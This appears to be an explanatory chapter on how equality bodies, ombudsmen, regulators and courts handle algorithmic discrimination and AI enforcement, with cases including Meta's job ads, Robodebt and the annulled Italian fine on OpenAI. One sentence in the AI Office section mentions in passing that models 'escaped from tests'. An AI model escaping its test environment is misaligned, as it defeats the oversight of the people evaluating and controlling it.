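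New York could assign and pay its bias auditors in the same way and repeat some of their calculations, which would probably make the impact ratios more accurate. But Gujarat's auditors were measuring against a legal limit, so an accurate reading could show that a factory was in breach. Local Law 144 sets no limit for impact ratios, so an accurate ratio of 0.40 on an employer's website would not show a breach.

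## Ombudsmen and equality bodies: findings that mostly do not bind

Unlike New York's auditors, an equality body can tell an employer that its selection method is unlawful if the method has an impact ratio of 0.40 and no good justification. In many countries, though, the body cannot make the employer act on that finding.

### What they review, and at what cost

An ombudsman investigates maladministration, meaning bad conduct by public bodies, such as long delays, unexplained decisions or needless harshness. Legal conduct can still be maladministration. The European Ombudsman's decision on AI standards is typical in that it concerned the Commission's conduct, not any AI system.

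An equality body deals with discrimination, often by companies too. Names do not reliably distinguish equality bodies from ombudsmen. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman is an equality body, and France's Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights) is both.

| | Ombudsman | Equality body | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it investigates | Public bodies | Employers and companies, often public bodies too | Anyone covered by the law it enforces |
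| Access | Free, usually after a complaint to the agency itself | Free, usually without a lawyer | Free, but the regulator has a lot of say in how far it investigates |
| Test | Proper conduct | Equality law | Its own statute, such as the GDPR |
| Usual outcome | Recommendation | Mediation or an opinion; a binding decision in some countries | Order or fine |

The woman whose résumé scored 41 could go to an equality body without paying for an expert or risking having to pay the employer's legal costs. EU directives that countries had to implement by June 2026 let each country decide whether its equality bodies issue binding decisions or non-binding opinions.

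France's Défenseur des droits cannot make binding decisions, but it can obtain information from companies and public authorities, according to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). If someone ignores its recommendation, it can issue an injunction with a deadline, which is not binding either. Its final sanction is a special report in the official gazette that names the offender.

Few complaints to the Défenseur lead to a formal decision. In 2025 it received 125,666 complaints, of which 6,362 concerned discrimination, and issued 268 formal decisions, or about one for every 470 complaints. It handles admissible complaints mainly through mediation, which it tried in 60,353 of the cases it closed that year. Of those, 72% ended in a settlement. A settlement may suit an applicant who wants a recruiter to read her résumé, but it does not establish whether the software discriminates.

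### Meta's job advertisements

In June 2023 the campaign group Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann took Meta to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. They asked whether Facebook's advertising algorithm discriminated by sex and age when it chose who would see job advertisements.

Global Witness had tested this by buying advertisements for real jobs. It ran them in France and the Netherlands for two days at a time between February and April, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains the settings. Facebook makes advertisers pick an objective, and Global Witness chose to have its advertisements shown to the people most likely to click on them. The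 only other limit it set was that viewers be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there.

In the most lopsided Dutch results, 97% of the people who saw a receptionist advertisement were women and 96% of those who saw a mechanic advertisement were men, according to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. Ekklesia, a British news site, reports that 79% of those who saw a chef advertisement were men. Across six countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic jobs and women 78.6% of the audience for preschool teaching jobs.

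If equal numbers of women and men could have seen the advertisements, a man was about 3% as likely as a woman to see the receptionist job (3/97), and a woman about 4% as likely as a man to see the mechanic job (4/96). Having more women than men on Facebook might explain the first result but would make the second even harder to explain. The experiments do not show why the algorithm did this, and only Meta had the data to find out. Women may have clicked on receptionist jobs more often, or other advertisers may have outbid Global Witness for one group.

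The Institute ruled on 18 February 2025 that the experiments established a presumption of indirect discrimination, so Meta's Irish company, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had to rebut it. *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview with the complainants' lawyer Berty Bannor, reports that Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Bannor also says that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses data such as age, interests, location and gender.

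Meta did not refute that the gender data could promote stereotyping. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the algorithm learns from clicks. If women click on receptionist jobs slightly more often, the algorithm may show women more of these jobs, which gives men fewer chances to click on one.

Meta had said publicly that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. That rule restricts advertisers, but Global Witness had not targeted by gender and still got these results.

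According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, and that Meta had not shown it did so. The Institute found discrimination because Meta had the burden of proof and had not rebutted the presumption. The complaint about age failed, although the experiments had also found differences between age groups. The court in *Bridges* had also faulted the police for not checking their software, but it made no finding of bias.

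An organisation with good records can rebut such a presumption. In December 2022 the Institute presumed that exam-monitoring software at VU Amsterdam, a university, had disadvantaged a Black student who had trouble getting it to detect her face. The university then produced log data showing that she had not done worse than other students. In October 2023 the Institute found that the software had not discriminated against her, but it faulted the university for handling her complaint carelessly.

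The ruling on Meta does not bind the company. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that, according to experts, a court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the case went further. Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told her that the ruling could lead to a fine from the data protection authority, where the complainants had also filed a complaint.

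The French complaint, based on the same research, led to a similar result. On 10 October 2025 the Défenseur des droits found indirect sex discrimination, recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory, and gave it three months to report what it had done. Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. A year later, Bannor called the Dutch ruling a precedent but did not mention any resulting change to Meta's algorithm.

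### The Finnish credit applicant

A Finnish lender scored a credit applicant partly on gender and language. The man, who had asked for credit to pay for online purchases, complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman. The lender could not simply disagree, because the Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal and asked it to prohibit the practice.

The tribunal did so in March 2018 and attached a *conditional fine* of €100,000, which the lender, Svea Ekonomi, would have to pay if it continued. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes the finding as direct multiple discrimination, meaning that several protected characteristics worked together, in this case his sex, his youth and Finnish as his first language. The scoring also counted his rural address against him. The ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, told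 the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset that the case showed anyone could suffer discrimination.

The ombudsman investigated and argued the case, and the tribunal decided it. The applicant therefore got a free advocate and a binding order, and the lender got a hearing before a body that had not brought the complaint. The tribunal could not award the applicant compensation, which he would have had to seek in court.

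The Finnish tribunal treated gender in a scoring formula as direct discrimination, whereas the Dutch Institute treated an algorithm that can use gender as indirect discrimination. The classifications differ because the Finnish formula gave men fewer points whatever they wanted to buy, while the effect of gender on Facebook varied with the advertisement. Direct discrimination is much harder to justify, so Meta may have benefited from the Institute's classification.

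According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, Svea Ekonomi's country manager objected that lenders must be free to make their own overall assessment and that no outside body should define credit criteria. The tribunal had only excluded some criteria, and Svea Ekonomi could still choose among the rest.

The manager also said that the whole industry used such methods. If so, an order against one lender could not solve the problem. Eight years after the tribunal's decision, Finland's financial supervisor found that some lenders still had not assessed whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law (FIN-FSA, *Supervision release 8 April 2026*, 2026).

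### The Dutch childcare benefits report

In 2014 the Dutch tax office stopped paying childcare benefits to families who used a particular childminding agency, because it suspected the agency of fraud. The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, investigated the treatment of 232 families and published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play") in August 2017. He found that the tax office had been disproportionately harsh. It had stopped the money without first establishing that each family had done something wrong, and parents had then waited far too long for decisions on their objections. He recommended an apology and compensation.

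These families were a small part of a scandal that affected tens of thousands of parents and brought down the government in January 2021. The courts had offered parents little help. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted that parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit.

The Ombudsman's report did not cover the self-learning model that the tax office used to select benefit applications for checks. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as a risk indicator was discriminatory. It fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021. An ombudsman usually starts from complaints, and parents could complain about stopped payments and unanswered letters but not about a risk score they had never heard of.

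### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed calculation, not a learned model. From 2016, the government compared the annual income recorded by the tax office with the earnings people had reported every two weeks while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person did not supply evidence such as old payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job, claims benefits for the second half and reports her income correctly. Averaging treats this as A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the system calculates a debt of A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in total, although she owes nothing.

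The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the scheme in April 2017 after many complaints. The Ombudsman criticised the confusing letters, the poor help for people who received them, and the burden of finding old payslips, and made eight recommendations, which the department accepted. The Ombudsman also concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, which was true only in the sense that the arithmetic was correct. The report did not address whether the law allowed the government to calculate debts this way. A second report in 2019 followed up on the recommendations.

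A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, concluded in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Commission found that the departments responsible had misled the Ombudsman's investigators, and that the government had then used the 2017 report to defend the scheme. It recommended legally requiring department heads to help the Ombudsman with investigations.

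The Ombudsman's silence on legality mattered because the government was avoiding a court ruling on it. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled several times from March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the decisions stayed unpublished. The Ombudsman could have raised the question publicly without waiting for a lawsuit.

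The office was more direct in an August 2025 report on another automated benefits system. It found that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of nearly 1,000 jobseekers. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the computer system kept cancelling them without this step.

### How weak are non-binding findings?

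The Finnish order is a useful comparison for the findings that did not bind anyone.

| Finding | Response | End of the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, April 2017 | Clearer letters and more help, but averaging continued | Government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 |
| Childcare benefits, August 2017 | No compensation at first | Compensation for these families began in December 2019 |
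| Finnish credit scoring, March 2018 (binding) | The lender had to stop or pay €100,000 | Immediate for this lender |
| Meta in the Netherlands, February 2025 | No reported change to the algorithm by October 2026 | Open |
| Meta in France, October 2025 | Meta rejected the finding | Open |

None of the four non-binding findings fixed the main problem quickly, and the two against governments took more than two years. One of them arguably made matters worse, because the government could quote the Ombudsman's statement that the debts were accurate. The fault was in what the report said, though, and a binding report with the same conclusion would have done more harm.

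These cases are not typical, since people remember them partly because the organisations resisted. An evaluation of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that more than three quarters of the institute's findings of discrimination led to measures, according to a September 2025 letter from the Dutch government to parliament. Many organisations can comply easily. A French university, for example, dropped its minimum income for applicants to a part-time teaching post after the Défenseur des droits called it discriminatory. To comply, Meta, by contrast, would have to change how it delivers advertisements, which is how it earns its money.

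A non-binding finding can also help someone win a binding ruling. In 2025 a French employment tribunal ruled for a disabled worker whose employer claimed to have had no other suitable job for her. The Défenseur had listed three years of vacancies that the company could have offered her, and the tribunal relied on the list. The employer had to pay €10,000 for discrimination, among other sums. The Défenseur submitted its views to courts in 120 of its 268 decisions in 2025. Its annual report mostly describes cases in which judges agreed with it, so the report does not show how often they do.

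Defenders of these institutions can reply that they settle questions that courts never reach. A man who never saw the receptionist job ad had no reason to sue, because he did not know that Facebook had shown it almost entirely to women. Campaigners could bring the issue to the Institute without finding him. A company can also ask the Institute about its own conduct. The dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged people with a darker skin colour or a non-Dutch background, and it asked whether it could adjust the algorithm. In September 2023 the Institute answered that it could and must. Breeze would have found it hard to get a court ruling on this question, since nobody had sued.

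The finding Breeze received came closer to settling the matter than the one Meta received in France, because Breeze wanted an answer and Meta rejects the one it got. When the other side disagrees, a finding mainly gives a regulator or judge a public, reasoned starting point. That is still valuable to a complainant who could not have paid for the investigation.

### The role of these bodies under the AI Act

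The AI Act does not let equality bodies decide whether a system breaches its rules, but it brings them into decisions by authorities that can. Besides the access to documents under Article 77, they have a role at three points:

- If a provider reports a serious incident involving a breach of fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform them.
- If the authority finds a risk to fundamental rights while investigating a system, it must inform them and cooperate with them.
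- Before requiring changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people, the authority must consult them.

If an equality body concludes in 2028 that the résumé scorer disadvantages women, it could therefore pass its analysis to an authority that can take the product off the market. The authority would not have to agree. It also has to apply the AI Act's requirements, so a good case under equality law may not be enough for it to act. Meanwhile, the equality body can continue under its own law, and in many countries it can support the applicant in court.

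## Regulators and courts: who may decide, and who has the last word

Unlike most equality bodies, an authority that can take a product off the market can make binding findings. A company can challenge such a finding by arguing that the authority had no right to decide the case, which lawyers call a lack of *competence*, or that it ordered something outside its powers. The company can also ask a court or tribunal to overturn the decision because the authority got the facts or the law wrong.

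These arguments have different consequences for the rejected applicant. Suppose a data protection authority finds that the résumé scorer breaches the GDPR, and a court annuls the finding. If the judges thought the scorer was lawful, she has lost. If they thought another country's authority should have handled the case, whether the scorer is lawful remains undecided, and she may have to wait years for a new investigation to start.

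### Italy's fine on OpenAI

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about it in the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data, and in April it suspended the order on nine conditions.

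The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's 2023 turnover.

| Issue | The Garante's conclusion | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training on personal data before the launch | €9 million, together with the next two |
| Transparency | It had not told users or anyone else about the use of their data for training | Included above |
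| Age checks | It had no way to check users' ages | Included above |
| Data breach | It reported the bug to Ireland's authority but not to Italy's | €320,000 |
| Disobeying an order | It ran an information campaign without agreeing the content with the Garante | €5.68 million |
| False statements about people | No conclusion; the Garante sent this issue to Ireland | None |

Most of the evidence came from dates and documents. OpenAI said it had relied on its *legitimate interests*, a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned. But it did not finish the first draft of that assessment until 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. The Garante therefore did not need to decide whether OpenAI's interests justified the training, and left that question to Ireland too.

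OpenAI's privacy policy was only in English, and new users could not read it before they entered their data. OpenAI pointed out that it had published research papers on its training methods since 2019. The Garante replied that ordinary people had no reason to look for them. OpenAI's terms required users between 13 and 18 to have their parents' permission, but the registration process did not check for it.

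None of the breaches that led to the fine concerned what the model wrote. The issue closest to the model itself was its false statements about people, and the Garante passed it on because OpenAI was still working on it.

### Why the court annulled it

Under the GDPR's *one-stop-shop*, one national authority takes the lead on a company that operates in several EU countries. Suppose the logistics company has its European headquarters in Rotterdam and the rejected applicant lives in Madrid. She can complain to the Spanish authority, but the Dutch one becomes the *lead supervisory authority* and drafts the decision. The Spanish authority can object to the draft, and if the two cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against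 it on its own territory.

OpenAI moved from one situation to the other during the Italian case. It founded an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, and Ireland's authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had already notified OpenAI of its charges but did not decide on the fine for nearly nine more months. The Garante tried to respect the change by keeping the breaches it considered finished and sending those it considered ongoing to Ireland.

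On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, annulled the whole decision. The judge, Damiana Colla, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT affected people in several EU countries, so a lead authority has to handle the case if there is one.
2. The GDPR has no explicit rule for an establishment that appears while a case is pending. In a 2019 opinion, however, the European Data Protection Board concluded that pending cases then move to the new lead authority, unless the old one has already made a final decision.
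3. The Garante argued that this applies only to ongoing breaches. But the Board wrote that the problem concerns "mainly" such breaches, which implies that finished ones can move too.
4. If competence depended on the type of breach, a judge would have to examine the merits before knowing whether the authority was allowed to act.
5. The Garante should therefore have transferred everything to Ireland in February 2024.

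Colla did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections, including those to the findings on training, transparency and age checks. She made each side pay its own costs, partly because the questions were new.

The fourth step is less convincing than it looks, because a judge can often classify an allegation without deciding whether it is true. "OpenAI failed to report the bug within 72 hours" concerns conduct that ended on 23 March 2023, whether or not it was a breach. Other allegations are harder to classify. The Garante treated the lack of a legal basis at launch as finished and the suitability of the basis OpenAI chose later as ongoing, but two authorities could easily draw that line differently.

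The annulment may have left some of OpenAI's conduct with no authority to judge it. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that a lead authority has competence only because the company is established in its country, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. If DeepSeek set up a genuine subsidiary a month before the first fine, all the pending cases could end.

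*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, is more optimistic and expects the Irish authority to consider the merits of the case. Under the Board's 2019 opinion, evidence gathered by the previous authority stays usable. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle whether Ireland has jurisdiction.

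So far nobody has tested either view. The Garante could appeal to Italy's highest court, but the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists neither an appeal nor an Irish decision. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante's decision was the only final one any European authority had issued on ChatGPT's launch.

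### Clearview: does the law apply at all?

In the OpenAI case, everyone accepted that some European authority could apply the GDPR to ChatGPT, at least once Europeans were using it. Clearview AI, an American company, disputed that European authorities had this power over it. The company collected billions of photographs from the internet and sells a search engine for faces, mostly to police forces. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data.

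A tribunal overturned both measures in October 2023. Clearview's customers were by then foreign law enforcement and security agencies, and the tribunal thought this put the company's work outside UK data protection law. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025. It held that the exclusion for foreign states' activities does not cover a private company that sells them a service, and that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider the breaches themselves.

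The Commissioner won on competence and the Garante lost, but neither result established whether the company had broken the law. A dispute over competence can take three years before any appeal judge looks at what the software does.

### One lead authority or many

Clearview has no establishment in the EU either, so several authorities pursued it separately. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million, and the Netherlands later added €30.5 million. These authorities repeated much of the same investigation and could have disagreed about the law. Having a single lead authority avoids both problems, and companies know whom to ask. The arrangement also worked for the French drivers whose complaints led the Dutch authority to fine Uber.

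The criticism is mostly about Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. PPC Land reports a claim by the privacy group noyb that companies have paid only 0.6% of the fines Ireland has announced. It also describes a May 2018 complaint about Meta that was still before the EU's General Court in January 2025. In September 2025 Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist, Niamh Sweeney, as one of its commissioners.

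The 0.6% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies generally don't pay while they are appealing. It partly measures how slowly the courts work. Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'* reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025 and imposed more than €530 million in fines after four large inquiries. The Commission is active, though these figures don't show that it picks the right cases.

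Other authorities have some control over a lenient lead authority. In a case about WhatsApp, they objected to Ireland's draft decision, and the Board required a substantially higher fine. They can also take urgent provisional measures of their own. A quick order can be effective. In an early example, within weeks of the Garante's order of March 2023, OpenAI had added age checks, a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training. These powers are much less useful when the lead authority produces no draft and nothing is urgent.

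The AI Act goes further by having one EU body supervise general-purpose models. Writers at Tech Policy Press see a trade-off between the consistency of central enforcement and national authorities' knowledge of local conditions. Local conditions probably matter more for a hiring tool, which has to comply with national employment law, than for the documentation of a model that is the same everywhere. Even so, MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* reports that several governments resisted losing powers to the AI Office.

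### What the AI Office may do

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can start by requesting documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can access the model through the interface that customers' software uses, or examine its source code.

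The Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has given serious and substantiated grounds for concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

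Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce it. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documents ready. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models.

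Receiving a request does not mean that a provider has breached anything, and this also applies to the later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped from tests. The AI Office can also find fewer kinds of breach than its powers suggest. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright, summarise their training data and, for the most capable models, manage systemic risks. It contains no general requirement that such a model be fair. If the vendor built its résumé scorer on a chatbot's model, the AI Office could recall that model for a serious systemic risk, but the authorities that supervise the scorer would be responsible for dealing with any penalty it gave applicants for employment gaps.

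### Ordering a company to delete a model

In some cases, American regulators have gone further than a recall and made companies destroy their models. Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would apply facial recognition only if they turned it on, when it was on by default for most of them. The company also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts and used customers' photos to develop facial recognition for sale to businesses.

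Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photographs of former users, the facial data it had collected without consent, and every model or algorithm it had developed with them. The reasoning is that a company still profits from the deception if it deletes the data but keeps the model. The order against Rite Aid imposed a similar requirement.

The FTC's remedy against Everalbum was based on how the company got its data, so the FTC did not have to show that the models were inaccurate or biased. Such a remedy may not correct a model's behavior. Suppose the vendor trained the résumé scorer on 50,000 résumés and had no right to use 2,000 of them. After a deletion order, the vendor could train a new model on the remaining 48,000. If supervisors at its earlier customers disliked career breaks, the new model would probably learn to penalize gaps as the old one did.

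Deletion can also be disproportionate. The 2,000 résumés are 4% of the data, but the vendor loses the whole model because it can't easily remove their influence from the weights. Retraining a small scorer might take an afternoon. Retraining a frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a regulator would hesitate to order deletion, and the developer would have a strong reason to fight the order in court.

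### Why a settlement is not a tested finding

Everalbum agreed to its order in a settlement. As in the Rite Aid, Earnest and Pieces cases, the duties were binding but nobody had to prove the allegations. Everalbum may have settled because a trial would have cost more than compliance.

The FTC's case against Rytr shows how little may remain of such an order. Rytr sells a writing assistant that had a function for drafting customer reviews. The FTC alleged that a user could enter a few words and get a long review full of invented details, and that some subscribers had produced enormous numbers of them. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 barred it from offering any service for generating reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then one of two dissenting commissioners, objected that a tool isn't illegal just because somebody might use it for fraud.

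A year later, Ferguson was chairman and the commission's membership had changed. In December 2025 the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside. It concluded that its complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Rytr had not won an appeal, and no court had examined the tool.

The FTC's reversal may have corrected a weak case, reflected a change of politics, or both. Ferguson's objection has some force, since honest customers can use a drafting tool too. The original majority could answer that a tool that makes up product details the user never supplied has few honest uses. A judge would have had to choose between these arguments and give reasons, and a new FTC majority could not simply have cancelled the judgment.

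Some disputes end even less formally, through an agreement with the company. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training Grok on European users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September without a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, describes the latest such result. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents can read, but promised not to after talks with the Commission. The Commission states that such training would breach the GDPR, but it does not name the companies or announce a formal decision. Users were protected before the training began, which is better than a fine three years later. But a competitor that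 disagrees with the Commission's view of the law has no decision to read or contest.

### A fresh decision or a check on legality

When somebody contests a decision, the result depends on what the reviewing body may reconsider. In a *merits review*, the body decides the case again, often with new evidence, and its decision replaces the regulator's. In a *legality review*, it checks whether the regulator had the power to act, followed a fair procedure, applied the law correctly and reached a conclusion that a reasonable authority could reach. If the decision fails any of these tests, the body usually cancels it and sends the case back to the regulator.

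Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, had a merits review of a privacy ruling against it. Between 2018 and 2021 it used facial recognition in more than 60 stores to check every visitor against a list of people it associated with theft or violence. It deleted non-matching faces within a fraction of a second. In 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had collected sensitive data without consent and had not properly informed its customers. She accepted that the chain had a real problem with crime, but considered scanning every visitor disproportionate.

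The Administrative Review Tribunal decided the case again in February 2026. It held that Bunnings did not need consent, because the company could reasonably believe the system was necessary to deal with serious crime and protect its staff. But it upheld the findings that Bunnings had failed to inform customers and had inadequate privacy practices.

Both bodies knew what the cameras did, but they differed over how much weight to give to violence against staff and to an intrusion that lasted milliseconds for most people but affected everybody. A court that could review only the legality of the decision might well have left Kind's finding in place, since her balance was defensible. The tribunal could weigh these factors for itself, so its view of proportionality replaced hers.

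According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, a Luxembourg court in March 2026 annulled the €746 million fine that the country's data protection authority had imposed on Amazon in 2021 over targeted advertising. The judges largely agreed that Amazon had breached the GDPR, but found that the authority had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate. The authority can now reconsider. The annulment of a fine is therefore little evidence of how the company behaved. The court upheld most of the findings of breach against Amazon, while one of the main findings against Bunnings was overturned and nobody has reviewed those against OpenAI.

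The AI Act uses both kinds of review. If the Commission fines a provider of a general-purpose model, the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission orders a recall, the courts can check whether the order is lawful but cannot replace it with one of their own.

### Who is better placed to decide

Regulators have more expertise and better access to evidence than courts. They can start a case because of a newspaper article, as the Garante did, and demand documents that no applicant knew existed. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how companies voluntarily show the Commission AI products before launch, which lets it identify serious risks and influence the design while it is still easy to change. A regulator could later find it awkward to condemn a product whose design its own staff had discussed, although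 the Commission keeps this work separate from its formal inquiries.

A judge usually knows less about AI than a regulator does and depends on what the two sides bring. The Hague court could not inspect SyRI because the government would not let it. In a dispute between an applicant and a vendor, the side with the better experts has an advantage. But judges don't choose their cases or negotiate with the defendant, and they are much harder to replace after an election. They also have to answer the losing side's arguments in public, at least those they reach.

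Delay affects both regulators and courts. More than three years passed between ChatGPT's launch and the annulment in Rome, and by then OpenAI had long since replaced the models in question. PPC Land cites an estimate that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. A few very large cases probably account for most of that money, so the share of decisions in doubt may be much smaller. Still, a company facing a large fine has good reason to appeal, and a regulator that expects an appeal may prefer to settle.

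In Europe, courts have the last word on the GDPR. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that national courts must fully review a data protection authority's decision on a complaint, not just whether the authority handled it properly. If the authority dismisses the rejected applicant's complaint, she can ask a judge to examine the substance. She cannot insist on a fine, because the Court held in September 2024 that an authority that finds a breach may decide not to fine the company if it has already put things right.

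She also cannot get compensation from the authority, because only a court can award it. She would have to sue the logistics company with whatever evidence she has, and pay at least some of the costs in advance. A regulator's finding that the scorer was unlawful would help her a great deal, but she does not have to wait for one. In January 2023 the Court of Justice accepted that a person can complain to an authority and sue at the same time, and left it to national law to prevent contradictory decisions.
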